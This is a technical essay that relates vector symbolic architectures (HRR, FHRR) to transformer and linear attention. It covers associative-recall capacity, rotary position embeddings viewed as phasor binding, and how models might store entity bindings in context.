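Plate showed in the 1990s that the number of items an HRR vector can hold grows in proportion to its number of components, and put the capacity at no less than 0.16 bits per component. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, replaced his approximations with a full calculation. For a clean-up list of $L$ vectors, the probability of choosing the right one is

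$$p = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-h^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, \big[\Phi(h+s)\big]^{L-1}\, dh, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The right value's score is on average $s$ standard deviations above the others, and the integral gives the probability that it beats all $L-1$ of them.

For a small error rate $\varepsilon$, a simpler approximation gives the number of components needed:

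$$d \approx 4N\,\big[\ln(L-1) - \ln(2\varepsilon)\big]$$

With 1,000 candidates and a 1% error rate, the vector needs 43 components per pair, or 36 with a tighter version of the approximation. Doubling the number of pairs doubles the required length, while doubling the number of candidates adds fewer than three components per pair.

The same formula fits HRR, FHRR, binding by permutation and binding by random orthogonal matrices. Frady and colleagues checked it in simulations that stored sequences of letters and spaces. Retrieved information peaked at nearly 0.4 bits per component for this alphabet of 27 symbols and at over 0.5 for large alphabets. At these peaks a fair share of the answers are wrong, and Plate's approximations were poor at such loads. A 128-component vector can therefore return about 64 bits, while 1,000 choices from a list of 1,000 items contain about 10,000 bits. Kleyko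 and colleagues list later decoding methods that reach 1.2 to 1.4 bits per component.

### Learned and correlated vectors

These formulas assume independent random vectors, but a trained network's keys usually have directions in common. If the keys in the example have an average cosine of 0.3 with each other, the cross-talk in the 128 × 128 matrix rises from 0.25 to about 0.87, because the factors on the wrong values are no longer small and random in sign. In softmax attention, the weight on the right value drops from 99% to 73%. Longer query vectors don't help the matrix, but they let an attention head restore the weight to 99% by raising the scores to 18 times the cosine.

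Training can also reduce the noise by making keys perpendicular, which works in the matrix if a text contains at most 128 different keys. For a single memory vector, *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) reports that a recurrent network that learned its own codes did not outperform existing VSAs with random codes.

Ganesan and colleagues project HRR vectors to make them unitary, which keeps training stable and also lets a memory hold more pairs. They tested this by storing a sum of bound pairs, unbinding with one member of a pair and taking the dot product with the other. The dot product should be about 1 for a pair in memory and 0 for any other. They had difficulty using more than 10 pairs with Plate's original vectors, but with projected vectors the dot products stayed near 1 and 0 even for 1,024 pairs in 256 dimensions.

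At this load, however, the formula above gives the response to a single query a standard deviation of 2.0, so the response often can't show whether a pair is present. The projection makes the responses correct on average and removes the extreme values, but cross-talk remains.

Ganesan and colleagues trained networks to assign labels to documents from very large sets of labels. With standard HRR vectors, the networks guessed at random. With the projection, they learned, and an HRR output layer could be up to 99.55% smaller than a conventional one with similar or better accuracy, although it still performed poorly with 670,000 labels. The network learned to produce a vector from which the right labels could be unbound, but the label vectors were random and fixed. The experiment therefore keeps the random vectors that the capacity theory needs, which an attention layer with learned keys and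 values does not.

### Recall in trained models

*Zoology* (2023) introduced the standard test for learned keys, multi-query associative recall (MQAR). The model reads a list of key-value pairs, such as "A 6 B 3 C 7", then sees some of the keys again and must output the value after each one. The pairs change with every sequence, so the model can't memorise them in its weights. The test was partly motivated by a result on ordinary text, where an attention model with 70 million parameters recalled associations better than a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion.

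Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured capacity by training small models on MQAR with a vocabulary of 4,096 keys and 4,096 values. Softmax attention solved the task in every setting they tried. Linear attention with a state of $R$ numbers retrieved about $R/32$ pairs, or about 32 pairs when $R = 1{,}024$. At a fixed state size, capacity changed little when they varied the number of parameters from 0.27 to 4.4 million, and most ways of dividing the state among heads gave similar results.

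This is close to the VSA prediction. When a memory of $R$ numbers holds $R/16$ pairs, $s$ is 4, and the formula for random vectors gives an accuracy of 64% with 4,096 candidates. The trained models got about half of the pairs right at this load. Learning the keys and values apparently gave linear attention roughly the same capacity as random codes, but no more than that.

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, found the same dependence in Mamba, a model with a fixed-size state. Their simplified Mamba layer is linear attention preceded by a short convolution, which brings each key together with the value that follows it. When Koren and colleagues projected a trained model's state back onto the vocabulary, it approximately reproduced the table of keys and values. The layer recalls a value with probability

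$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{R}{N}} - \sqrt{2 \ln L}\right)$$

where $L$ is now the size of the vocabulary. The first term is the sensitivity $s$ from the VSA theory, and the second approximates the highest score among $L$ wrong candidates. For the matrix of the worked example, this formula gives 63%, against 65% from the calculation above.

Koren and colleagues derived their law from the theory of hashing, which compresses items into short codes, so its agreement with the VSA formula is good support for both. The accuracy of trained simplified models followed the predicted curve. The full Mamba did too, but only after they fitted a constant to the data. They report the best of several training runs at each size, which suits a measurement of capacity but overstates what a typical run achieves. They also prove that any fixed-size state needs memory at least proportional to the number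 of pairs times the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

Two other papers found similar limits. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), a gated linear-attention model needed a larger state to recall more pairs, while softmax attention had a mean accuracy of at least 99.9% in every setting. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) reports that Gated DeltaNet gets worse once the number of associations exceeds what its state can hold.

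A model can fail to recall pairs even when its state is large enough to hold them. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Boesch and Wee (2026) studied small models whose state held 1,024 numbers. Models that could recall 32 pairs fell to chance with only four pairs when a stretch of irrelevant tokens separated the pairs from the query. A softmax model scored 100%. Boesch and Wee then trained the same fixed-state model on short distances and gradually lengthened them, which raised its accuracy from 2.1% to 100%. Success still depended partly on chance, since seven of ten runs succeeded with this method and one of ten without it, but the result shows that the state was already large enough.

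Adding the short convolution to a gated delta-rule layer also raised accuracy with 32 pairs from 52% to 98% without enlarging the state, although tuning the learning rate alone raised it to 87% without the convolution. When comparing whole architectures, one can easily mistake the effects of convolution or tuning for a difference in capacity.

### Copying and recall in language models

Copying requires a model to retrieve every token of a passage in order. Lindqvist and Orvieto first trained single layers to copy random tokens, supplying the correct previous tokens at each step. The number of tokens copied correctly was about $R/30$, almost the same as in MQAR. At the state size of one layer in their language models, plain linear attention copied 91% of 4,096 tokens correctly. KDA, with the same amount of state, copied 49%, because many of its channels kept letting stored information fade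 when they should have retained it.

They then compared language models with about 340 million parameters, trained on ordinary web text with a window of 4,096 tokens. The next table shows how often a softmax model and DeltaNet, a delta-rule model, correctly predicted the next token of a passage they had already processed once. DeltaNet predicts about 50% of tokens correctly from the wording alone, without having processed the passage before.

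| Length of the passage | Training | Softmax | DeltaNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,048 tokens | ordinary text | 95.4% | 56% |
| 4,096 tokens | ordinary text | 33% | about 50% |
| 4,096 tokens | plus copying | 100% | 99.8% |
| 8,192 tokens | plus copying | 3% | above 62% |

After ordinary training, DeltaNet gained almost nothing from processing a passage of 4,096 tokens. Extra training on copying fixed this without changing the size of its state, so a lack of space can't have been the cause. But the extra training also reduced DeltaNet's accuracy at predicting text without the source passage from 49.4% to 22.4%.

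In ordinary text, the gap between the two kinds of model is narrow but deep. Lindqvist and Orvieto looked at rare pairs of adjacent tokens that had already occurred in the same text. The second token of such a pair makes up only 1.7% of all tokens. On these tokens, four linear models had a prediction loss 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than softmax attention, compared with differences of −0.02 to 0.04 nats elsewhere. (A nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms.)

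Since these cases are so rare, learning recall reduces a model's training loss very little. When Lindqvist and Orvieto inserted repeated sentences and gave more weight to tokens that benefit from distant context, the linear models matched a normally trained softmax model on long-distance repeats, but their perplexity on general text rose by 2.0 on average.

### Errors that more pairs should cause

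If a store superposes bound pairs, accuracy should decline gradually as pairs accumulate, and the number of pairs at which the decline begins should be proportional to the size of the store. Linear attention behaves this way in MQAR, where Lindqvist and Orvieto found a smooth decline. A larger vocabulary should also cause more errors, because the right item must be distinguished from more candidates. When they quadrupled the vocabulary, the capacity of linear attention fell from $R/32$ to $R/36$.

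Under plain superposition, old and new pairs should also degrade equally, because the order of addition doesn't affect the sum. Plain linear attention came fairly close to this in the copying test, where its accuracy on the last 16 tokens was 0.88 times its accuracy on the first 16. Models with the delta rule were more accurate on recent tokens, with a ratio of 1.41.

Softmax models show none of this at the loads in these experiments. A head with fixed query and key lengths slowly loses weight to wrong keys as the cache grows. In the worked example, the right value would still receive half of the weight with about 93,000 pairs in the cache, and the contributions of the other values would mostly cancel out because they are so many and unrelated.

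In the copying test, a softmax model's accuracy fell from 100% to 3% when the passage grew from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. Cross-talk can't explain this drop, because doubling the number of stored pairs only doubles the variance of the noise. The drop came when the text exceeded the lengths the model was trained on, and Lindqvist and Orvieto note that this model marks position with rotary embeddings.

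Counting which wrong values a model returns could further distinguish the three stores, because accuracy figures don't show what kind of errors it makes. Cross-talk in HRR resembles no particular value, so an overloaded memory should be about as likely to return a value that never occurred in the text as one that did. A softmax head averages only values from its cache and should mostly confuse pairs whose keys are similar. A matrix lies between the two, with a slight bias toward stored values that grows as keys overlap more.

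## Rotary position embeddings as phasor binding

The softmax model that stopped copying correctly beyond 4,096 tokens encodes position with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), one of the most widely used methods in current language models. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced RoPE, which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by angles proportional to position. This rotation is FHRR binding when each pair is written as a complex number.

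### From rotations to binding

Group the components of a key into pairs and read each pair $(a, b)$ as the complex number $a + ib$. RoPE gives the $j$-th pair a fixed angle $\theta_j$. At position $n$ it multiplies the $j$-th complex number by $e^{in\theta_j}$, which rotates the pair by $n\theta_j$. If $z = (e^{i\theta_1}, e^{i\theta_2}, \dots)$ is the list of phasors for one step, a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ become

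$$q \odot z^m \qquad \text{and} \qquad k \odot z^n$$

The vector $z^n$ is a fractional power encoding of the number $n$, and FHRR binds vectors by elementwise complex multiplication. RoPE therefore binds every key to its position, with the key as filler and the position as role.

The dot product of two real vectors is the real part of the product of their complex versions, with one of them conjugated. For the rotated vectors this gives

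$$\mathrm{Re} \sum_j q_j z_j^m\, \overline{k_j z_j^n} = \mathrm{Re} \sum_j q_j \overline{k_j}\; e^{i(m-n)\theta_j}$$

Conjugating a phasor reverses its angle, so only the difference between the two positions remains. For example, suppose a query and a key are both $2 + i$ and each position adds a quarter turn. At positions 3 and 1 they become $1 - 2i$ and $-1 + 2i$, with a dot product of −5. At positions 4 and 2 they become $2 + i$ and $-2 - i$, and the dot product is again −5.

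EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings*, a blog post that introduced the method to many English-speaking researchers, argues in the opposite direction, starting from the requirement that the score depend only on the query, the key and $m - n$. A given query and key at the same position must then have the same score wherever that position is, so the lengths of the complex numbers can stay fixed. The angle that position adds must grow by the same amount at each step, since otherwise the same two neighbouring tokens would score differently early and late in a text. This leaves multiplication by $e^{in\theta_j}$.

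RoPE needs pairs of coordinates because a single real number of magnitude one can only be 1 or −1, so it cannot rotate gradually. VSAs that bind by multiplying real components have the same difficulty with fractional power encoding. Schlegel, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2026) avoid it in *Real-Valued Hyperdimensional Sequence Representations with Hadamard Product Binding and Shift Equivariance* by using position vectors made of sines and cosines, and call one of their designs "conceptually related" to RoPE. They say the main difference is that RoPE puts position into the attention mechanism, whereas they bind their position vectors to the elements of a sequence and add up the results.

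This remark is the clearest statement of the VSA parallel in print, though it is only one paragraph in a paper on another subject. Most of the mathematics comes from people who were not making the comparison. Su and colleagues used rotation matrices, and EleutherAI used complex numbers. On the VSA side, Yeung and colleagues identified fractional power encoding with random Fourier features, a standard tool for approximating kernels.

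The original transformer added a vector of sines and cosines to each word vector. In VSA terms, it superposed word and position, whereas RoPE binds them by multiplication. If one summed the vectors of a whole text, "cup red" and "red cup" would give the same total with added positions but different totals with rotated ones. EleutherAI found that RoPE also worked better than adding learned position vectors to the words. In models with about 125 million parameters, perplexity was 15.78 with RoPE, 16.59 with the added vectors, and 16.46 with a third method, which adds a learned number to each attention score according to distance. RoPE also differs from the added vectors in encoding relative position and in acting at every layer, so this result isn't evidence for binding as such.

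### The position kernel

By default the angles are $\theta_j = 10000^{-2j/d}$, where $d$ is the number of components in a key and $j$ starts from 0. With eight components the four angles are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token. The similarity of two position vectors in FHRR is the mean cosine of their angle differences:

| Distance | Angle 1 | Angle 0.1 | Angle 0.01 | Angle 0.001 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
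| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 10 | −0.84 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 63 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.86 | −0.84 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

Similarity generally falls with distance, but positions 63 tokens apart are more similar than adjacent positions. After 63 tokens, the fastest phasor has made almost exactly ten turns and the next fastest has made almost exactly one, so both are nearly back at their starting angles.

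Real heads have more pairs, typically 64 or 128, which smooths out most of these accidents. In the limit of very many angles spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, the kernel is

$$K(r) = \frac{1}{\ln 10000} \int_{0.0001}^{1} \frac{\cos(r\theta)}{\theta}\, d\theta$$

which is about 0.97 at distance 1, 0.68 at 10, 0.44 at 100 and 0.19 at 1,000. From 10 tokens to 1,000, every tenfold increase in distance costs about a quarter. *Beyond Real* (2025) calls this positive, decaying function the characteristic curve of RoPE.

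FHRR usually draws its angles at random from the whole circle, as Kleyko and colleagues do, which gives it the sinc kernel. Positions 1 and 2 are then unrelated, apart from chance similarities of about 0.09 with 64 phasors. Schlegel and colleagues illustrate other distributions, including one that makes similarity fall linearly to zero. RoPE's angles are fixed rather than random, and because they cluster near zero, its kernel has a much longer tail than either.

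Movahedi and colleagues found a possible reason for crowding the angles in this way. When a few random phasors are used to approximate the softmax kernel, the best spread of frequencies depends on the angle between the query and the key. If all angles are equally likely, the best spreads follow a distribution close to RoPE's but declining slightly faster. Trained queries and keys may not meet that assumption.

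Both FHRR and RoPE keep only the real part of the complex product. *Beyond Real* describes an extension of RoPE that also uses the imaginary part, which has sines in place of cosines. Over the same logarithmic range of angles, the sines average about 0.18 at distance 10 and 0.16 at distance 1,000, so the imaginary part hardly fades over distances at which the real part loses most of its strength.

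### Where the match ends

FHRR vectors consist of phasors, but the components of queries and keys can have any magnitude. With $\varphi_j$ for the angle of $q_j$ minus the angle of $k_j$, the score is

$$\sum_j |q_j|\,|k_j| \cos\big((m-n)\theta_j + \varphi_j\big)$$

The position kernel above is the special case in which all the magnitudes are equal and all the $\varphi_j$ are zero. Training can give a head a different kernel by making some pairs' magnitudes large and others small. If only the pair with angle 0.001 has a large magnitude, the score at distance 100 is still 0.995 of its value at distance 0. If only the pair with angle 1 has a large magnitude, the score drops to 0.54 of its value at distance 0 after a single token.

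Multiplying the bound key by the conjugate of the position vector restores the key exactly, even if the key's components have unequal magnitudes, because the position vector consists of phasors. The key itself would make a poor role vector, however, because multiplying by $k$ and then by its conjugate scales each component by $|k_j|^2$.

The matrices that produce the queries and keys also make no use of the pairing. Multiplying by a complex number takes two real parameters, whereas a real matrix that maps one pair of coordinates to another has four. A standard transformer therefore does complex algebra only in the rotation. *CRoPE* (Lou, Xu and Wong, 2026) replaces the query and key projections with complex ones, which removes nearly half of the parameters in the attention block, and reports a negligible effect on performance.

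A larger difference is that RoPE does not rotate the values. Position affects how well a key matches the query, but once the softmax has set the weights, the head returns the same value vector whether it came from 2 tokens back or 2,000. In a VSA sequence memory, each element is bound to its position, and unbinding with a position returns the element stored there. A RoPE head can do the equivalent lookup, but its output does not encode the position.

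The key-value cache stores each rotated key separately, as it would any other key, so binding keys to positions does not create a superposition from which they must be recovered.

### Linear attention adds the rotated keys together

Without the softmax, the sum does exist. A linear-attention layer with RoPE stores

$$S_t = \sum_{n \le t} v_n \,(k_n \odot z^n)^\dagger, \qquad o_t = \mathrm{Re}\big[S_t\,(q_t \odot z^t)\big]$$

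where † denotes the conjugate transpose. Every term binds three things: the key to its position by the FHRR product, and the result to the value by Smolensky's outer product. All the terms share one matrix, and the rotated query unbinds them. This is much closer to a VSA memory than anything in a softmax layer with RoPE, although the outer product keeps it from being pure FHRR.

One can also count positions backwards from the current token. Multiplying the columns of $S_t$ by $z^t$ gives a matrix $T_t$ that the layer updates by

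$$T_t = T_{t-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(z) + v_t k_t^\dagger$$

and reads with the unrotated query. At each step the layer binds the entire memory to the vector for one position, which pushes every stored pair one token into the past, and then adds the new pair. Movahedi and colleagues prove that the two forms are equivalent. Schlegel and colleagues describe the same operation for VSA memories, where shifting a stored sequence takes one binding instead of re-encoding every element, and mention streaming data as a use for it.

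The position kernel matters more here than in softmax attention. Take the prompt "cup red hat blue cup", give all five tokens the same key, and let the query at the end ask for the token two places back by setting $q = k \odot z^{-2}$. With the four angles above and the scores scaled to a maximum of 1, linear attention returns

$$0.64\,\text{cup} + 0.88\,\text{red} + \text{hat} + 0.88\,\text{blue} + 0.64\,\text{cup}$$

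The word at the right position is "hat", but "cup" has the largest total, 1.28. If the angles were drawn uniformly from the circle, the other four words would have expected weights of zero, leaving only chance cross-talk. Softmax attention can still find "hat" with RoPE's angles. If it multiplies these scores by 30, "hat" receives 94% of the weight. RoPE's smooth kernel suits a mechanism that sharpens scores afterwards, but a memory that relies on dissimilar position vectors would do better with FHRR's kernel.

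RoPE can still help in linear attention. Su and colleagues list compatibility with it among the method's advantages, and when EleutherAI added RoPE to small Performers trained on characters from Wikipedia, the loss fell sharply, though not to the level of softmax attention. Movahedi and colleagues argue that rotation needs to be combined with decay. A memory that only rotates keeps every key-value pair at full strength back to the first token, with an abrupt cutoff there. In signal processing, such a cutoff smears a signal's frequencies into each other, and tapering the signal reduces the smearing. A forget gate tapers the memory by gradually weakening older pairs.

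*Elucidating the Design Space of Decay in Linear Attention* (2025) gives the condition under which rotation and decay are compatible. If the gate shrinks the whole memory by one factor, scores still depend on relative position. If the factor varies across components, the two coordinates of each rotated pair must share the same factor, because shrinking one more than the other turns the circle traced by the rotation into an ellipse. This halves the number of decay rates the layer can choose, and the paper's experiments use a single factor instead.

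### Rotating the values

García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026) object in *RoVE* that RoPE leaves the value pathway "position-blind", and they rotate the values along with the keys. Su (2025), RoPE's inventor, had already raised this possibility in *The Road to Transformer Upgrades*, noting that it seems unpromising at first glance because a rotated value carries its absolute position.

Rotating the output back by the position of the query removes the absolute position:

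$$z^{-m} \odot \sum_n \alpha_{mn}\,(v_n \odot z^n) = \sum_n \alpha_{mn}\, v_n \odot z^{\,n-m}$$

The head now returns a sum of values, each bound to its distance from the query. VSA researchers store a sequence in one vector the same way, except for the attention weights. The rotation also lets the output distinguish word orders that a standard head can confuse. Let "red" have the value 1 and "blue" the value 2, let each step be a quarter turn, and let a head attend equally to the two preceding tokens. A standard head returns 1.5 for both "red blue" and "blue red". A head with rotated values returns $-0.5 - i$ for "red blue" and $-1 - 0.5i$ for "blue red".

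García-Castellanos and colleagues describe the result as a convolution whose weights come from attention, and say that researchers in computer vision, robotics and language modelling independently arrived at the same operation. Among variants of softmax attention with RoPE, this one can most plausibly be described as binding what it returns. However, the role is a position, so a head still doesn't bind "red" to "cup".

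### How trained models use the frequencies

Su and colleagues justified RoPE partly by the decay of its kernel, which should make distant tokens matter less. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go!*, dispute that this decay explains RoPE's success. The decay appears if the query and key start out aligned, with every $\varphi_j$ equal to zero. If their components are independent normal random numbers, the expected score is zero at every distance. For any query $q$ and distance $r$, the key $k = q \odot z^r$, which is the query bound to the vector for $r$, scores highest at exactly that distance. *HoPE* (2024) likewise found that attention in trained models followed a U shape rather than declining steadily. It fell over nearby tokens and rose again for the first tokens of the text.

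To find out which frequencies a model relies on, Barbero and colleagues measured the length of each coordinate pair in the queries and keys of Gemma 7B, a Google language model with 128 pairs per head. These lengths limit how much a pair can contribute to the score. On average over ten Shakespeare quotations, the slowest-rotating pairs were by far the longest at every layer. The values, which RoPE doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern.

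A few heads, mainly in the first and last layers, relied instead on the fastest pairs. Barbero and colleagues found that these heads attend by position alone. One in the first layer attends to the preceding token, much like the first head in the idealised transformer that completes "cup red hat blue cup". Such a head can give every token the same key $k$ and set the query to $k \odot z^{-1}$, which matches the token one place back, and Gemma's heads come close to this construction. Without position encoding, a head can't do this reliably, because repeated words have identical keys.

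In VSA terms, these heads use position as a role, and the slow pairs carry content that is barely bound to position at all. Barbero and colleagues suspect that the slow pairs serve as channels for meaning and point out that such channels fail in long texts. At the default setting, the slowest pair turns about twice in 128,000 tokens, so a matching key can end up pointing the wrong way. Llama 3 reduces the problem by raising the constant 10,000 to 500,000. Barbero and colleagues instead stopped rotating the slowest quarter of the pairs, which leaves those components unbound, and trained models with 2 billion parameters from scratch:

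| Position encoding | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, FlanV2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| RoPE | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| RoPE with 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| Slowest quarter not rotated | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Slowest three quarters not rotated | 4.530 | 6.511 |

Removing the slowest rotations did no harm, which supports the idea that the model wasn't using them for position. The gain over ordinary RoPE is tiny, particularly on FlanV2, and the texts were only 8,000 tokens long, a length over which slow pairs barely turn anyway.

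Lengths show only which frequencies a head could use. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, 2025) provides more direct evidence of which ones heads do use. In language models with RoPE, how much a head relied on position or content corresponded closely to the frequencies it used. On artificial tasks that required only position or only content, changing which frequencies the heads could access changed whether the transformer succeeded. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) argues that this division of labour can leave part of a head's dimensions of little use for retrieving distant information.

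Low frequencies also cause problems when a text is longer than those in training. *Fourier Position Embedding* (Hua, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) treats the score as a sum of waves, one for each pair. A wave that doesn't complete a full cycle within the training length will, in a longer text, reach phases that didn't occur in training. For a training length of 512 tokens, this applies to every angle below $2\pi/512 = 0.012$, which includes two of the four in the worked example. The method sets these angles to zero. Linear layers and activation functions also mix frequencies, so the method gives each remaining pair a weighted sum of several waves instead of one.

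One test of Fourier Position Embedding required models to retrieve a five-digit number hidden in meaningless text. The models had 1.2 billion parameters and had trained on 512 tokens. With ordinary RoPE, accuracy fell to zero at twice that length, as abruptly as in the copying test, but with Fourier Position Embedding it stayed stable. The advantage was smaller in a fine-tuned model that summarised government reports. There, Fourier Position Embedding raised scores from 11.35 to 12.50 on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and by less on shorter and longer texts.

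Fourier Position Embedding improves on RoPE by moving away from FHRR. It replaces each phasor with a sum of phasors, which generally doesn't have unit magnitude. For example, the magnitude of $e^{i\theta n} + 0.5\,e^{2i\theta n}$ ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, depending on $n$. Multiplying by the conjugate therefore no longer undoes the binding exactly.

RoPE's phasors also never return to exactly the same angle, since no whole number of one-radian steps makes a full turn. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) proves that this limits what a transformer can count. If every phasor repeated after some number of tokens, the model could recognise, in texts of any length, patterns that depend on position modulo a fixed number, such as a symbol that occurs only at even positions. Ordinary RoPE instead lets a model look back a fixed number of tokens, within a bound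 that depends on numerical precision. In the paper's experiments, ordinary RoPE acted like a preference for nearby tokens and sometimes made distant ones harder to find.

*qFHRR* (Snyder, Poursiami and Parsa, 2026) is an existing VSA with repeating phasors. It rounds every angle to one of $K$ evenly spaced values, so binding becomes addition modulo $K$. The rounding is meant to save memory. With $K = 8$, each component takes 3 bits, and bound vectors still have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the exact ones. If such phasors encoded position, the code would repeat after at most $K$ tokens, which is the property that Jerad and colleagues' result requires.

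### Learned and content-dependent rotations

Nothing in the algebra requires the angle to be a multiple of position. Cheng, Sun and Lu (2026), in *Learning to Rotate*, compute it from the time of an event, in a system that predicts which posts LinkedIn users will engage with. A small network turns the timestamp $T$ into one angle per pair, and the layer adds the usual angle for position $p$, scaled by a learned number $\lambda$:

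$$\Theta_j = \omega_j f_j(T) + \lambda\, p\, \theta_j$$

During training, $\lambda$ dropped from 1 to 0.044, so the model ended up relying almost entirely on time. The gains were small but consistent. For long views of a post, the probability of ranking a positive example above a negative one rose from 0.7597 to 0.7633.

This still binds with phasors, but it doesn't use a fractional power encoding. Because $f_j$ is nonlinear, the difference between two angles depends on when the events happened as well as on the time between them. This is deliberate, since behaviour on a Monday morning differs from behaviour on a Saturday night.

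Cheng and colleagues also tried rotating by a content feature, namely whether a post came from the user's own network. They conclude that this did no better than ordinary RoPE and that fixed properties belong in the embedding, though their figures show slight improvements on four of six measures. Either way, one yes-or-no feature in a recommendation system is a weak test of whether content can serve as a role.

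Movahedi and colleagues' Selective RoPE makes the rotation depend on content in language models. Each token contributes its own list of phasors $z_t$, and the update of the memory becomes

$$T_t = T_{t-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(z_t) + v_t k_t^\dagger$$

leaving out the decay that they combine with it. The angle between a key and a later query is now the sum of the angles that the tokens in between contributed. Suppose the word "not" contributes half a turn and every other word contributes nothing. The score then changes sign with each "not", and the layer keeps track of whether their number is even or odd. Ordinary RoPE can't do this, because its angle counts all tokens alike. Movahedi and colleagues report that Selective RoPE improved gated linear attention on recall, copying and tasks that require tracking a state, and also in language models with 370 million parameters.

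The rotations in all these methods commute (their order makes no difference), which is unavoidable for an encoding of position. If $R(x)$ is the rotation for position $x$ and scores depend only on differences, then $R(x)^\top R(y) = R(y - x)$. It follows that $R(x)R(y) = R(x+y)$, and since $x + y = y + x$, the rotations commute. The same holds for images, where a position has a row and a column. EleutherAI rotates half of the pairs by row and the other half by column, and *Rethinking RoPE* derives general constraints for any number of dimensions from the theory of continuous groups.

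Content-dependent rotations avoid this restriction because the product of the rotations between a key and a query can depend on token order without depending on absolute position. Such a layer would bind like GHRR, which uses non-commuting matrices, rather than like FHRR. Delta-rule layers already have part of this structure. They multiply the memory by $I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$ at each step, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and these matrices generally don't commute when keys overlap. When $\beta_t$ is between 0 and 1, however, they shrink the memory along the key instead of rotating it, so they erase old bindings that a rotation would preserve.

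## Where bound information should be readable if the analogy holds

RoPE binds keys to positions. To follow a text, a model must also keep track of pairs that only the text defines, as in this prompt:

"The red box holds a key. The blue box holds a coin. The blue box holds the"

The right continuation is "coin", so the model must have stored which object belongs to which colour. If it did so by VSA-style binding, the pair should be readable at particular places and respond to particular edits. (In this section, "key" in quotation marks is the object in the red box, and a key without them is the vector that an attention head compares with its query.)

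### Three ways to store the boxes

Let the colours be roles and the objects fillers. Product storage multiplies each object by its colour and adds the results in the residual stream of a single position. With circular convolution, that gives

$$s = \text{red} \circledast \text{key} + \text{blue} \circledast \text{coin}$$

Matrix storage passes each object through a matrix that belongs to its colour, as MBAT does:

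$$s = M_{\text{red}}\,\text{key} + M_{\text{blue}}\,\text{coin}$$

(Vectors are columns here, so matrices multiply them from the left.) The matrices may also write to separate subspaces, which gives each colour its own slot.

Separate storage never forms a sum. Each object stays at its own position, and a matrix $T$ writes the colour next to it, in directions that the object vectors don't use:

$$x_{\text{key}} = \text{key} + T\,\text{red}, \qquad x_{\text{coin}} = \text{coin} + T\,\text{blue}$$

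A later head computes its keys from the colours and its values from the objects, so the model combines colour and object only when it processes a query. The idealised transformer that completed "cup red hat blue cup" works this way. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) describes a variant with abstract tags. The model adds the same tag to "blue" and "coin", then searches for the object whose tag matches the queried box's tag.

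All three formats need an early step that brings "blue", or a tag for it, to the position of "coin", so finding "blue" there doesn't favour any of them. The formats differ in later steps. In an idealised model, the first layer copies each colour to its object. With product storage, that layer's feed-forward network then has to multiply the two, because attention only multiplies vectors by single numbers. A head in the second layer adds up the products at the second full stop, and a head in the third copies the sum to the final "the", where another feed-forward network unbinds it with "blue".

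With matrix storage, the second layer has one head per colour, each writing to the full stop through its own matrix, and a head in the third layer reads the blue slot. Separate storage doesn't use the full stop, and a head in the second layer finds "coin" directly. Real models spread these steps over many more layers, so only the order of the steps is a prediction.

| | Product storage | Matrix storage | Separate storage |
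| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs readable before the question | second full stop, layer 2 | second full stop, layer 2 | at "key" and "coin", layer 1 |
| Role needed to read "coin" there | yes, as an input to the probe | yes, as a choice of probe | no, but the colour is needed to pick the position |
| "Coin" readable at the final "the" without a role | after unbinding, layer 3 | after the blue slot is read, layer 3 | after the lookup, layer 2 |
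| Values of "key" and "coin" swapped at the last retrieval step | still "coin" | still "coin" | "key" |
| Keys swapped instead | still "coin" | still "coin" | "key" |
| Keys and values both swapped | still "coin" | still "coin" | still "coin" |
| More boxes | gradual decline, wrong objects from anywhere | few errors until slots run out | errors mostly between boxes with similar keys |

A probe at "coin" can barely distinguish the formats, because the residual stream there starts out as the vector for "coin". Finding both objects at the full stop is not enough either, since a plain sum of word vectors would also contain them. To separate binding from the mere presence of features, *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines binding information as how much a representation reduces uncertainty about which combinations of features are present. A stricter version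 subtracts the information the representation carries about the features alone.

For the boxes, always using the same two colours and two objects holds the features constant, so only the pairing varies and there is exactly one bit to find. Five boxes allow 120 pairings, or 6.9 bits. Huang and colleagues estimate the information from a probe's prediction loss, so their estimate of the binding information is too low if the probe is too weak.

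### Swaps and growing numbers of boxes

The swaps in the table exchange entries in the key-value cache at the layer where the final "the" retrieves its answer. With separate storage, exchanging only the values puts the object "key" under the blue box's cache key. Exchanging both keys and values has no effect, since a head's output is a sum and the order of its terms doesn't matter. With the other two formats, the full stop has already collected the pairs by that layer, so the cache entries at the objects no longer matter.

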